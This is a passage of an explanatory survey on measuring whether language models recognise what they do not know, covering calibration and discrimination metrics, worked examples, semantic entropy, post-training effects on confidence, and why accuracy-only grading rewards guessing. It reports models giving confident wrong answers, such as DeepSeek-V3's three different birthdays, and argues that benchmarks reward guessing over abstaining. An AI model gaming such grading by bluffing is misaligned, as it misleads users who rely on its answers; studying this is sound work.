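# Testing whether language models recognise the limits of their own knowledge

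## What does it mean for a model to know what it does not know?

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. People use these models to answer questions, and the models give wrong answers in the same fluent prose as right ones. Researchers call these plausible falsehoods hallucinations. For those who test these systems, whether a model "knows what it does not know" is the practical question of whether its output, or the numbers behind that output, can be used to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Researchers can study this without deciding whether a program can know anything. Most tests of language models don't measure it because they only count right answers.

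An accuracy score does not distinguish a confident wrong answer from an admission of ignorance. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, OpenAI's benchmark of 4,326 short questions that each have a single answer. The paper illustrates its grading with a question about which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst. Suppose one model replies "Virgil van Dijk", a second replies "I think it was van Dijk, but I'm not sure", and a third replies "I don't know". All three score zero for accuracy, but the first reply misleads the person who asked, while the second gives them reason to check the answer and the third gives them reason to look elsewhere.

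SimpleQA does somewhat better than a plain accuracy score because it grades the third reply separately, as "not attempted". The hedge in the second reply still doesn't affect its grade. Wei and colleagues grade a wrong answer as incorrect however much it is hedged, and a right answer as correct even with "I'm not sure" attached. A model that hedged all of its wrong answers and none of its right ones would warn users perfectly of its errors, but it would get the same grades as if it had never hedged.

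In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday, requesting a date only if the model knew it. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The real date is in autumn. "Sometime in autumn" would have been true and somewhat useful, but a test that requires the exact day would give it no credit. The disagreement between the three dates was a warning that the model was guessing, which a reader who saw only one of them would have missed.

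### Accuracy, coverage, calibration and discrimination

Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. Coverage is the share that it answers at all, rather than abstaining, which means declining to answer because of uncertainty. The two can differ widely. In tests by Wei and colleagues (2024), GPT-4o attempted 99% of the SimpleQA questions and got 38.2% of the full set right and 61% wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted 65% and got 28.9% of the full set right and 36% wrong. Which model did better depends on how harmful a wrong answer is, which accuracy does not measure.

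Coverage, the share of questions a model answers, means little without an error rate. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, pair it with selective risk, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. With $C$ correct answers and $E$ errors on $N$ questions, coverage is $(C+E)/N$ and selective risk is $E/(C+E)$. A model that abstains on everything makes no errors, but its coverage is zero and its selective risk is undefined.

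The other two properties concern confidence. Calibration means that a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. The idea comes from weather forecasting. *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (Murphy and Winkler, 1977) reported that American forecasters could give reliable probabilities of rain. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) called a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, 30% of the events to which he assigns a probability of 30% occur in the long run. Dawid also recognised a weakness in this criterion, which is that a forecaster could meet it by giving the long-run frequency of rain as his forecast every day.

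That forecaster's predictions lack discrimination. A confidence signal discriminates if it is higher on a model's right answers than on its wrong ones, whatever the exact values. The forecaster gave the same forecast for wet days as for dry ones, so nobody could use it to decide when to carry an umbrella.

### Two measures and a worked example

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) uses ten bins of equal width and the standard formula:

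$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. Lower values are better, and zero is perfect.

For discrimination the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots how many right answers a cutoff lets through against how many wrong ones, as the cutoff moves. The area under it has a simpler reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random: AUROC is the chance that the right one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half. With $n_+$ right answers scored $s_i^+$ and $n_-$ wrong answers scored $s_j^-$,

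$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac{1}{n_+n_-}\sum_{i=1}^{n_+}\sum_{j=1}^{n_-}\Bigl(\mathbb{1}[s_i^+>s_j^-]+\tfrac12\,\mathbb{1}[s_i^+=s_j^-]\Bigr)$$

A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what random numbers would achieve.

Two models could answer the same 100 questions and each get 60 right and 40 wrong. Model A assigns 60% confidence to every answer, while Model B assigns 95% to each right answer and 50% to each wrong one.

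All of A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 60%, so its ECE is 0. Its AUROC is 0.5 because all 60 × 40 = 2,400 pairs of a right answer and a wrong one are ties.

B's answers fall into two bins. The upper bin holds 60% of the answers, all of them right, with a stated confidence of 95%, so the gap is 0.05. The other 40% are all wrong and have a stated confidence of 50%, which makes the gap 0.50. The ECE is therefore 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.23. In all 2,400 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right answer has the higher confidence, so the AUROC is 1.

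| | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Answers shown if the cutoff is 90% | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 60% | 0.23 | 1 | 60 | 0 |

B is much more useful than A, even though A has a perfect ECE and B has a poor one. A cutoff that hides every answer below 90% confidence leaves B's user with 60 answers, all of them correct. No cutoff can separate A's correct answers from its errors, because a cutoff of 60% or lower shows all 100 answers, including the 40 errors, and any higher cutoff shows none.

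B's calibration is also easy to correct by rescaling its numbers. Anyone with a record of its past answers can read "95%" as 100% and "50%" as 0%, which reduces the ECE to zero. Dawid notes that statisticians had long suggested such corrections for forecasters, such as treating a forecaster's 30% as 20% if it rains on only 20% of the days he rates at 30%. Rescaling cannot add discrimination, so it would not help A, which gives all 100 answers the same number and so provides no information about which 40 are wrong.

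A's 60% is accurate for the test as a whole, which may be all someone needs to decide whether to use the model. B's raw numbers would mislead a user who took them at face value, since that user would expect about 20 of the 40 answers marked 50% to be right. But A's perfect score depends heavily on the choice of questions. If A got 30 out of 100 right on a harder set and still gave 60% for every answer, its ECE would rise to 0.30.

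The repair of B has a related weakness, since a correction fitted on one set of questions may not work on another. Terven and colleagues trained a component to decide which of a model's answers to show, and calibrated its scores on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA. It helped on TriviaQA, but on a second question set, NQ-Open, it scored worse than never answering under a scoring rule that penalises mistakes. The new questions may have weakened the underlying signal as well as the correction, so this result does not test the correction alone.

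Real models show a contrast similar to the one between Models A and B. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared the confidence that models state in words with the agreement among ten sampled answers. On 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right, stated confidence had the lower ECE, 0.033 against 0.068. But agreement had twice the resolution, a measure of how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from overall accuracy (Model A's resolution would be zero). Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the average. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question set, its calibrated value never rose above 0.50. These were Qwen2.5 models of at most 7 billion parameters, very small by 2026 standards, so these figures may not apply to leading systems. But a nearly useless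 signal can have a low ECE in any model, because this follows from the formula.

ECE depends on how answers are grouped into bins, because overconfidence and underconfidence within a bin cancel out. On the same 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues also tested a probe, a small classifier they trained on the model's internal activations. Its ECE was 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten. *Evaluating Persistent Calibration under Evolving Model Knowledge* (2026) avoids choosing bins by smoothing the data.

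AUROC ignores the size of the numbers entirely, so a model that put 51% on every right answer and 50% on every wrong one would score a perfect 1. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats this as a virtue, on the grounds that stated confidence is often on the wrong scale to begin with. That seems fair for a comparison of signals, and less fair for a doctor who has to weigh a 5% risk against a 20% one. The handling of ties matters too. *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) prints a formula that gives ties no credit, and taken literally it would hand Model A an AUROC of 0 instead of 0.5. (The Brier score, the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, mixes calibration with discrimination and puts B ahead of A.)

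### Where the confidence comes from

All of this arithmetic needs a confidence signal to work on. An evaluator can read one from five places:

- Token probabilities. A model assigns a probability to each token, a word or fragment of a word, before producing it. The evaluator combines the probabilities of the tokens that make up the answer. A variant, P(True), shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the probability of the word "true".
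- Stated confidence. The prompt asks for an answer along with a percentage.
- Agreement between repeated samples. The evaluator puts the same question many times, with some randomness switched on, and checks how often the same answer comes back. Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times and compared the frequency of the commonest answer with its accuracy.
- Verbal hedges, such as "probably", "I think" or "sometime in autumn".
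- Abstention, which has only two values but needs no interpretation of degrees.

These measures differ in how much compute they need and in what they can miss. Token probabilities require almost no extra compute, but they are available only if the developer exposes them. Stated confidence works with any chatbot. Repeated sampling would have exposed the birthday guesses, but it takes many times the compute of a single answer and, as Terven and colleagues point out, can miss an error that a model makes consistently. Hedges are the signal ordinary users see, and they are the hardest to score because someone has to decide how much doubt "I think" expresses.

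The evidence so far suggests that these five are not readings of one underlying quantity. Ghosh and colleagues asked their models for confidence in three formats, as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five verbal labels, and as a choice between answering and passing when a wrong answer lost two points and a right one earned one. They had set a rank correlation of 0.60 as the minimum for treating these as the same thing, but the three correlations were 0.13, 0.25 and −0.07. Of the 15,000 numerical replies, 13,121 gave a confidence of 90% or more, yet the model passed on about a quarter of those questions, even though a model that is 90% sure should answer at those odds.

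Token probabilities are unstable in a different way. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers from five open models on four question sets and measured the probability of each answer twice, once after the bare question and once after the prompt that had produced it. The average probability was 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the original prompt. The ranking of the answers also changed, and AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 in both comparisons, which was better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. A claim that a model "is well calibrated" is therefore incomplete without the signal used and, for token probabilities, the surrounding prompt.

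*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention broadly, as any response that refrains from directly answering the question, including one that states uncertainty or points out what makes the question unanswerable. It distinguishes abstention from refusal on grounds of policy, safety or copyright. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (Ravikumar, 2026) also separates the two, because mixing them would confound a capability score. A model that declines to describe how to make a poison may have every relevant fact, so its refusal is not evidence about the limits of its knowledge.

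### Different kinds of not knowing

The birthday is a real date that DeepSeek-V3 evidently had not learned. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024) calls such gaps model-specific, in contrast to matters unknown to humans in general. Kalai and colleagues explain that birthdays are a good source of these gaps because no pattern links a person to a date, so a model that missed the date in training cannot infer it. The same question may fall within one model's knowledge and outside another's, so an evaluator can label it only after asking the model.

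Other questions defeat every model, for reasons that lie in the question or in the state of human knowledge. What Socrates dreamed on the night before his trial is lost to everybody. Some questions are underspecified. Kirichenko and colleagues use the example of a dog whose vet has prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram: how much should the owner give her? The sum is trivial, but the dog's weight is missing, and a confident figure in milligrams could do harm. Still other questions rest on a false premise. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026) offers "Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?", and accepts the reply that leopards don't have wings. (AbstentionBench adds two more groups: questions whose answers have changed since the model's training, and questions that depend on personal opinion.)

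These cases call for different replies, and "I don't know" alone, though honest in all of them, is rarely the best one available. The model should admit ignorance of the birthday or look it up, ask the dog's owner for a weight, and correct the person who asked about the leopards.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell a defect in the question from a limit of their own. In its benchmark, UA-Bench, models respond to over 3,500 questions by answering, declaring the question itself uncertain, or declaring the answer beyond their abilities. Each kind of declaration is scored with F1, which runs from 0 to 100% and rises as a model catches more cases and mislabels fewer. On knowledge questions, Gemini 3 Flash was much better at recognising defective questions (72.0%) than its own limits (29.0%). The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, an older model, which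 scored 78.2% and 66.6%. A low score for recognising its own limits can mean that a model wrongly called the question uncertain or that it gave a wrong answer without any warning.

The reverse failure matters just as much to anyone relying on a confidence cutoff. ECE and AUROC, as defined above, assume that each question has a right answer, and the questions about winged leopards have none. Evaluators can still test whether confidence is lower on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) did this with five open models of 2 to 14 billion parameters. A simple classifier using the token-based confidence of each answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.84. The same kind of classifier separated answerable questions from unanswerable ones with an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.67.

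The result was worse on questions people had really asked. Wagner used 1,000 of them from a Reddit forum, half of which contained a false presupposition, and the models' raw confidence detected the false ones with an AUROC of 0.49 to 0.58, close to chance. The models answered the faulty questions as fluently as the sound ones. Asking them outright whether the premise held raised the best result only to 0.67. But on questions about made-up countries, the one model he tested reached an AUROC of 0.90, apparently because an unfamiliar name lowers the model's confidence. A false premise in familiar words doesn't have this effect, so a confidence cutoff that would stop a wrong birthday may well miss the false premise about leopards.

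## Do language models carry usable information about their own knowledge?

A test that rewards a model for flagging its ignorance makes sense only if something in the model's internal numbers, or in the spread of its answers, differs between the questions it gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Without such a signal, the model could do no better than give every answer the same average confidence, like Model A in the worked example above. Experiments since 2022 have mostly found a signal, though its quality depends on how the developers trained the model and when the evaluator measures the signal. It is less clear whether the signal reflects the model's own knowledge or just how hard the question is for anybody.

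### P(True), P(IK) and confidence in words

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) studied four of Anthropic's models, with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Most of the work used models trained only to predict text. On multiple-choice questions, the largest model was well calibrated, meaning that the probabilities it assigned to the options closely matched how often they were right. But when the researchers replaced the last option with "none of the above", both accuracy and calibration fell sharply. The models were evidently better at comparing options than at judging whether any of them was right.

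P(True) is the probability that a model gives to "true" when shown a proposed answer, and it tests whether the model can judge if that answer is correct. Kadavath and colleagues applied it to models' own answers in trivia, story completion, arithmetic, maths word problems and programming. The 52-billion-parameter model's answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right far more often than its answers overall. With no solved examples in the prompt, P(True) was near 50% for most answers and poorly calibrated, but including twenty examples largely fixed this.

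Models also did better at judging an answer when they were first shown several of their own attempts at the question. In the paper's example, the model is asked whether "James Monroe" is the right name for the third US president. It is first shown five attempts, with Jefferson appearing twice and Monroe, Adams and Washington once each, so the disagreement is visible. This worked well for short answers and less well for long ones. Models of every size were also better at judging smaller models' answers than their own, perhaps because a model has already rated its own wrong answers as plausible.

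P(IK), for "I know", is the model's estimate, before it proposes any answer, of the probability that it will answer a question correctly. Kadavath and colleagues had to train the model to make this estimate. They sampled 30 answers to each trivia question, so a question with 20 right answers appeared in the training data 20 times with the label "know" and 10 times with "don't know". They added a small output layer to the model and fine-tuned the whole model to predict the label. The table gives the AUROC of the 52-billion-parameter model after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks together.

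| Task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Maths word problems (GSM8K), never trained on | 0.624 | 0.752 |

A classifier trained only on trivia ranked arithmetic problems very well, but it was not far above chance on stories and word problems. It was often poorly calibrated on new tasks, usually by being underconfident.

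One result suggests that P(IK) reflects more than which topics are hard. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, the model gave a P(IK) of 18%. This rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question, although the training had used only questions without added text. However, the training target counts lucky guesses as knowledge, a flaw the paper acknowledges in a footnote. If a model picks numbers at random when asked to name a composite integer up to 100, it will be right about three times in four, so its target P(IK) will be about 0.75 even though it is guessing.

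Both measures need access to the model's internals or token probabilities. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, tested whether a model could write out its confidence instead. They fine-tuned GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction questions. Each came with GPT-3's own answer and a confidence level equal to GPT-3's accuracy on that type of question. They then tested the model on different questions, such as "Name any prime number below 208", which GPT-3 answered correctly much more often than the training questions (a median of 65% against 21%).

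On those questions, the written confidence had a Brier score of 0.220, where lower is better. Token probability scored 0.374, and a constant guess scored 0.341. On a second test set, of multiplication and division, token probability did best at 0.104, while a constant guess scored 0.153 and written confidence 0.155. Lin and colleagues say the skill generalises reasonably well to both sets. That seems fair for the first, but on the second the fine-tuned model's written confidence was no better than a constant guess.

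### Semantic entropy

Lin and colleagues also pointed out an ambiguity in token probabilities, which is that they measure uncertainty about wording as well as about fact. A model may split its probability between "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president" while being in no doubt about who the man was. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, got round this by measuring the spread of meanings. Their procedure has four steps:

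1. Put the question to the model several times, typically ten, with randomness switched on.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, and a second language model makes that judgement.
3. Work out the probability of each group, either by adding up the token probabilities of its members or simply by counting them.
4. Compute the entropy of the groups, a number that is zero if all answers mean the same and rises as they scatter:

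$$\mathrm{SE}(x)=-\sum_{c}p(c\mid x)\,\log p(c\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the question and $p(c\mid x)$ is the probability of meaning $c$.

Suppose a model answers the same question ten times, saying "Paris" four times, "It's Paris" three times, "Paris, France" twice and "Lyon" once. The entropy over the literal strings is 1.28, which looks like considerable doubt. Grouping the answers by meaning puts nine under Paris and one under Lyon, and the entropy drops to 0.33. DeepSeek-V3's three guesses at Adam Kalai's birthday each fall into a separate group, so their entropy is 1.10, the maximum for three samples.

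Farquhar and colleagues reported that semantic entropy detected wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning and 0.698 for P(True). The method is meant to detect arbitrary errors, which would change if the model were sampled again. Like other measures based on repeated samples, it misses errors that the model makes every time, because the entropy is then zero.

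*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect information at this level. It predicts that base models, which have only had the initial training to predict text, will be calibrated over groups of answers with the same meaning if they answer directly without reasoning first. The experiments support this, even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. The paper also predicts that later training can break this calibration. Results for three versions of the open model Mistral-7B fit that prediction. The base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were fairly well calibrated, but a version that had also been through preference training was not.

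### What post-training does to confidence

Developers turn a base model into an assistant in several stages, together called post-training. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. Preference optimisation, most commonly direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains it to make preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. Reinforcement learning (RL) rewards whole outputs, for instance when raters like them or a maths answer is correct. Pretraining and SFT penalise probabilities that depart from the frequencies in the training text. The later stages reward the model for making favoured responses more likely, without requiring their probabilities to match how often they are right.

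The best-known illustration of post-training's effect on calibration is a pair of plots in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). On a subset of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of subjects, the model's expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.007 before post-training to 0.074 afterwards. GPT-4 was still much better calibrated than GPT-3.5 on practice questions for the US medical licensing exam. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) found that answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time, while GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right 55% of the time.

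OpenAI's plots compare only the start and end of the process. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, examined the stages separately, using checkpoints that the developers of four open models had released from each stage. He measured overconfidence on 500 multiple-choice questions as the average probability a model gave its chosen option, minus its accuracy. Between SFT and preference optimisation, overconfidence rose in all four models, by 0.093 on average, while accuracy fell by only 0.005.

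A technique called temperature scaling can undo much of this. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for each option, and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and divides by the total. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one constant $\tau$ first:

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of option $i$. A $\tau$ above 1 flattens the probabilities and a $\tau$ below 1 sharpens them. The evaluator picks the value that minimises calibration error on a set of questions with known answers, then applies it to new questions.

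With two options and $\tau=2.5$, a confidence of 98% becomes 83%, 90% becomes 71% and 60% becomes 54%. The numbers all shrink towards 50% but keep their order, so AUROC, which depends only on the order, doesn't change. If post-training has roughly multiplied every logit by a constant, dividing by that constant restores the calibration, because the information that separates right answers from wrong ones was never lost.

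(With three or more options this is only approximately true. Scaling never changes which option comes first within a question, so accuracy is safe, but it can reorder questions. Take one question where the top two of four options have 54% and 46%, and another where the top option has 73.5% and the other three share the rest equally. At a temperature of 2 their top probabilities become 52% and 49%, and they swap places.)

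Kadavath and colleagues had already seen such a repair in 2022. An assistant model that they had trained with RL on human preferences looked badly calibrated, and a single temperature of 2.5 largely corrected it on three different evaluations. Moon's figures show the same thing stage by stage:

| Model | Rise in overconfidence, SFT to preference stage | Fitted temperature, before and after | Change in ECE after scaling | Change in AUROC |
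|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | +0.078 | 2.19, 3.57 | −0.006 | −0.015 |
| OLMo 2 | +0.135 | 1.49, 2.66 | −0.004 | −0.008 |
| Tulu 3 | +0.064 | 2.13, 3.12 | +0.006 | −0.016 |
| SmolLM3 | +0.094 | 1.95, 3.14 | −0.015 | +0.007 |

Each model needed a higher temperature after preference optimisation, but with that temperature its calibration error was about the same as before the optimisation. AUROC barely changed. These are related models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the table is weak evidence about frontier systems. GPT-4o seems to be similarly overconfident, though. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) needed a temperature of 4.1 to calibrate its multiple-choice probabilities, which left an ECE of 0.046.

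Other experiments suggest that the damage can go beyond sharpening. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) traced families of open models from base model through SFT and DPO to RL with checkable rewards, and found that the probabilities got sharper at every stage. Adjusting the temperature could fix that. But *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fine-tuned one 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in different ways on the same data, which included questions about whether its own answers were right. The AUROC was 0.879 after SFT and 0.809 after RL. Adjusting the temperature can't close that gap, because the difference lies mostly in how the answers are ranked.

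Moon also tested whether a correction carries over to new questions. He fitted a correction more flexible than a single temperature to P(True) on TriviaQA, then applied it to PopQA, which includes many questions about obscure people and things. Under a scoring rule where answering raises the expected score only if the answer is more than 75% likely to be right, the corrected models answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than if they had answered none. The single temperature that Kadavath and colleagues used for three evaluations may have worked by luck, or a change of scale may transfer better to new questions than the more flexible correction.

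### Confidence before, during and after reasoning

Most current models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, so an evaluator can take measurements at many points. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same maths problems. The first learned by SFT on a stronger model's correct solutions, and the second by RL with a reward for right answers. The third learned by on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own solutions and a stronger model supplies a target for every token. Li and colleagues then measured how concentrated the next-token probabilities were at different points in the reasoning.

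Before any reasoning, the distilled model's confidence best predicted which problems it would solve, with an average AUROC of 0.644 over four benchmarks, compared with 0.594 for the original model and 0.526 for the SFT version. The RL version averaged 0.320 and fell below 0.5 on every benchmark. Li and colleagues take this to mean that it doesn't reliably tell easy problems from hard ones. But reversing its ranking would raise its AUROC to 0.680, above the distilled model's, so on these benchmarks its confidence may well carry the information in reverse order. Temperature scaling can't correct this because it doesn't change the ranking, and a user without labelled examples wouldn't know to reverse it.

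The results were different after the full reasoning. The researchers sampled many solutions to each problem and compared a majority vote over all of them with one over only the most confident 10%. Using only the most confident solutions raised the RL model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4% and the distilled model's from 58.5% to 53.5%. The distilled model's confidence was informative early in a solution but later became misleading, until it was higher for wrong solutions than for right ones. These results come from one small model and one subject, but they show that a single calibration figure for a reasoning model can hide a signal that is informative at one point in a solution and reversed at another.

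### Do models use the signal?

A signal that only researchers can extract would be of limited use in a test that scores a model's behaviour. Two lines of work suggest that models themselves use something like confidence when they decline to answer.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic researchers traced part of the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or declines. They broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that respond to recognisable concepts, and followed how some features excite or suppress others. One group, labelled "can't answer", is active by default when a user asks the assistant a question. Features that respond to familiar names, labelled "known answer", suppress it. This happens when the model is asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, and it answers "basketball".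 When the question is about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the "can't answer" group stays active and the model declines. When the researchers artificially activated the "known answer" features, the model named a sport for Batkin as well.

This would explain one kind of hallucination. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. His name was probably familiar enough to switch off the default, even though the model could not recall his papers. Familiarity with a name is only a rough sign of knowing a particular fact. That fits Wagner's finding that token confidence revealed questions about made-up countries but not false premises in ordinary words. However, the researchers say the tracing method gave them satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

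Kumaran and colleagues studied the same question through behaviour. They turned SimpleQA into a four-option test and first measured each model's confidence with no way to abstain. They then asked the questions again, adding a fifth option to decline and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, although every question had one. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it declined far better than their difficulty, their wording or how easily the answers could be looked up. A rise of 0.1 in confidence cut the chance of abstaining by about 12 percentage points.

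The researchers tested for cause and effect in Gemma 3 27B, an open model whose internal activations they could alter. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining, then subtracted the average for 25 questions where that preference was weak. Adding this difference to the activations on new questions lowered the abstention rate to 7.0%, and subtracting it raised the rate to 66.5%. A statistical analysis attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of confidence from the abstention option to the answer options.

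That percentage is weaker evidence than it appears. The model picks whichever option has the highest probability, so shifting probability away from "abstain" is almost the same as not abstaining. The researchers also chose their 50 questions by the gap between answering and abstaining, so the difference they injected may partly represent a tendency to answer. The GPT-4o result avoids this problem because the confidence reading came before the model had the option to abstain, but it is only a correlation.

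Nor does acting on confidence guarantee good decisions. GPT-4o got 63.7% right when it had to answer everything, and 69.1% of the answers it chose to give. If its choices stayed the same in both rounds, it would have been right on about 60% of the questions it declined. That is a small difference for a model that gave up more than half of its answers, though the misleading warning in the prompt surely pushed it to decline too often. (How models respond to an explicit penalty for errors is a separate matter, which a later section takes up.)

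A model's stated confidence may predict whether it will stand by an answer better than whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer, rate their confidence, and later decide whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In four models without reasoning, numerical ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.51 to 0.68. The ratings predicted the later decision better, with an AUROC higher by a median of 0.20. Token probabilities predicted correctness better than the ratings did, at 0.62 to 0.80, but had no consistent advantage in predicting the decision.

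If the model simply declines whenever its stated confidence is low, that confidence will predict the decision well even if it reflects only noisy evidence about the answer. To address this possibility, Kumaran removed the part of stated confidence that overlaps with token probability. The remainder still predicted the decision but was close to chance at predicting correctness. This test assumes that token probability captures nearly all of the model's evidence about correctness, which is plausible for multiple choice and harder to check elsewhere.

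### Knowledge or difficulty?

Nearly all of these results could also arise if the models had learned only to recognise hard questions. Some questions are hard for every model because the facts are obscure or the sums are long. A model could therefore give low confidence where it tends to fail, and score well on AUROC, without any access to what it knows itself. Lin and colleagues' training labels encouraged this because each label was GPT-3's accuracy on a whole type of question. As they note, "10 × 10 = 100" might carry low confidence because most two-digit multiplications were hard for the model.

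Kadavath and colleagues tried to find out whether P(IK) reflects a model's own knowledge or only a general sense of difficulty. They took two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, with the same architecture but different pretraining data, and trained each to predict P(IK). They then compared the scores on trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong, where a general sense of difficulty should give both models similar scores. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions only it answered correctly and 0.408 on the questions only B did. Model B's averages were 0.477 on its own questions and 0.409 on A's. So each model had some information about itself, but this raised its average score by only about six percentage points. This is a hard test, because questions on which two similar models disagree are likely to be borderline for both.

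In a second experiment, each model was trained to predict the other's successes. Model B predicted its own successes better than model A did, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but the two models predicted A's successes equally well, at 0.863. If the signal were mainly self-knowledge, each model should have been clearly better than the other at predicting its own successes.

Moon ran a similar check in 2026 on OLMo 3 7B, which he had trained to abstain when its own P(True) was low. The trained model chose which questions to answer better than a rule based on surface features, but no better than a rule based on other models' accuracy or a copy trained on another model's labels. He concluded that it had learned a "difficulty prior" rather than self-knowledge. In a smaller run with a Qwen model, the model's own labels had a slight advantage, so the result may differ between models.

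A model's sense of how difficult a question is can help a user who only wants fewer wrong answers, even if the model knows nothing about itself. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 mini got 53% of its answers wrong on PopQA when it answered nearly every question. Keeping only the 56% of answers with the highest stated confidence lowered the error rate to 32% and kept 82% of the correct answers.

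The distinction between difficulty and ignorance matters more where a model's knowledge differs from that of other models. A model that judges only by difficulty will be overconfident about an easy fact it happens to have missed and underconfident about an obscure one it happens to have learned. Ordinary question sets can't reveal this, because on most of their questions, models know the easy answers and not the hard ones. To measure self-knowledge, an evaluator needs questions on which comparable models disagree, as in Kadavath and colleagues' test, and must then check whether each model's confidence matches which questions it answers correctly.

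## Why does grading by accuracy reward guessing?

On a test that counts only right answers, a model can't raise its score by abstaining, even if it can tell which questions it will get wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that this helps to explain why hallucinations persist. The *Nature* article revises *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, the September 2025 preprint with the birthday example. They prove that accuracy grading favours guessing and, under certain assumptions, that a model will make some errors after pretraining even if its training text contains none. They infer, rather than prove, that accuracy leaderboards keep finished models guessing.

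### The expected score of a guess

Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn 0. If a model's best guess has probability $p$ of being right, its expected score is

$$p\cdot 1+(1-p)\cdot 0=p$$

Abstaining always scores 0, so guessing has a higher expected score whenever $p$, the probability that the guess is right, is above zero. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a model that has no idea what someone's birthday is. If it guesses "September 10", it has a 1-in-365 chance of scoring a point.

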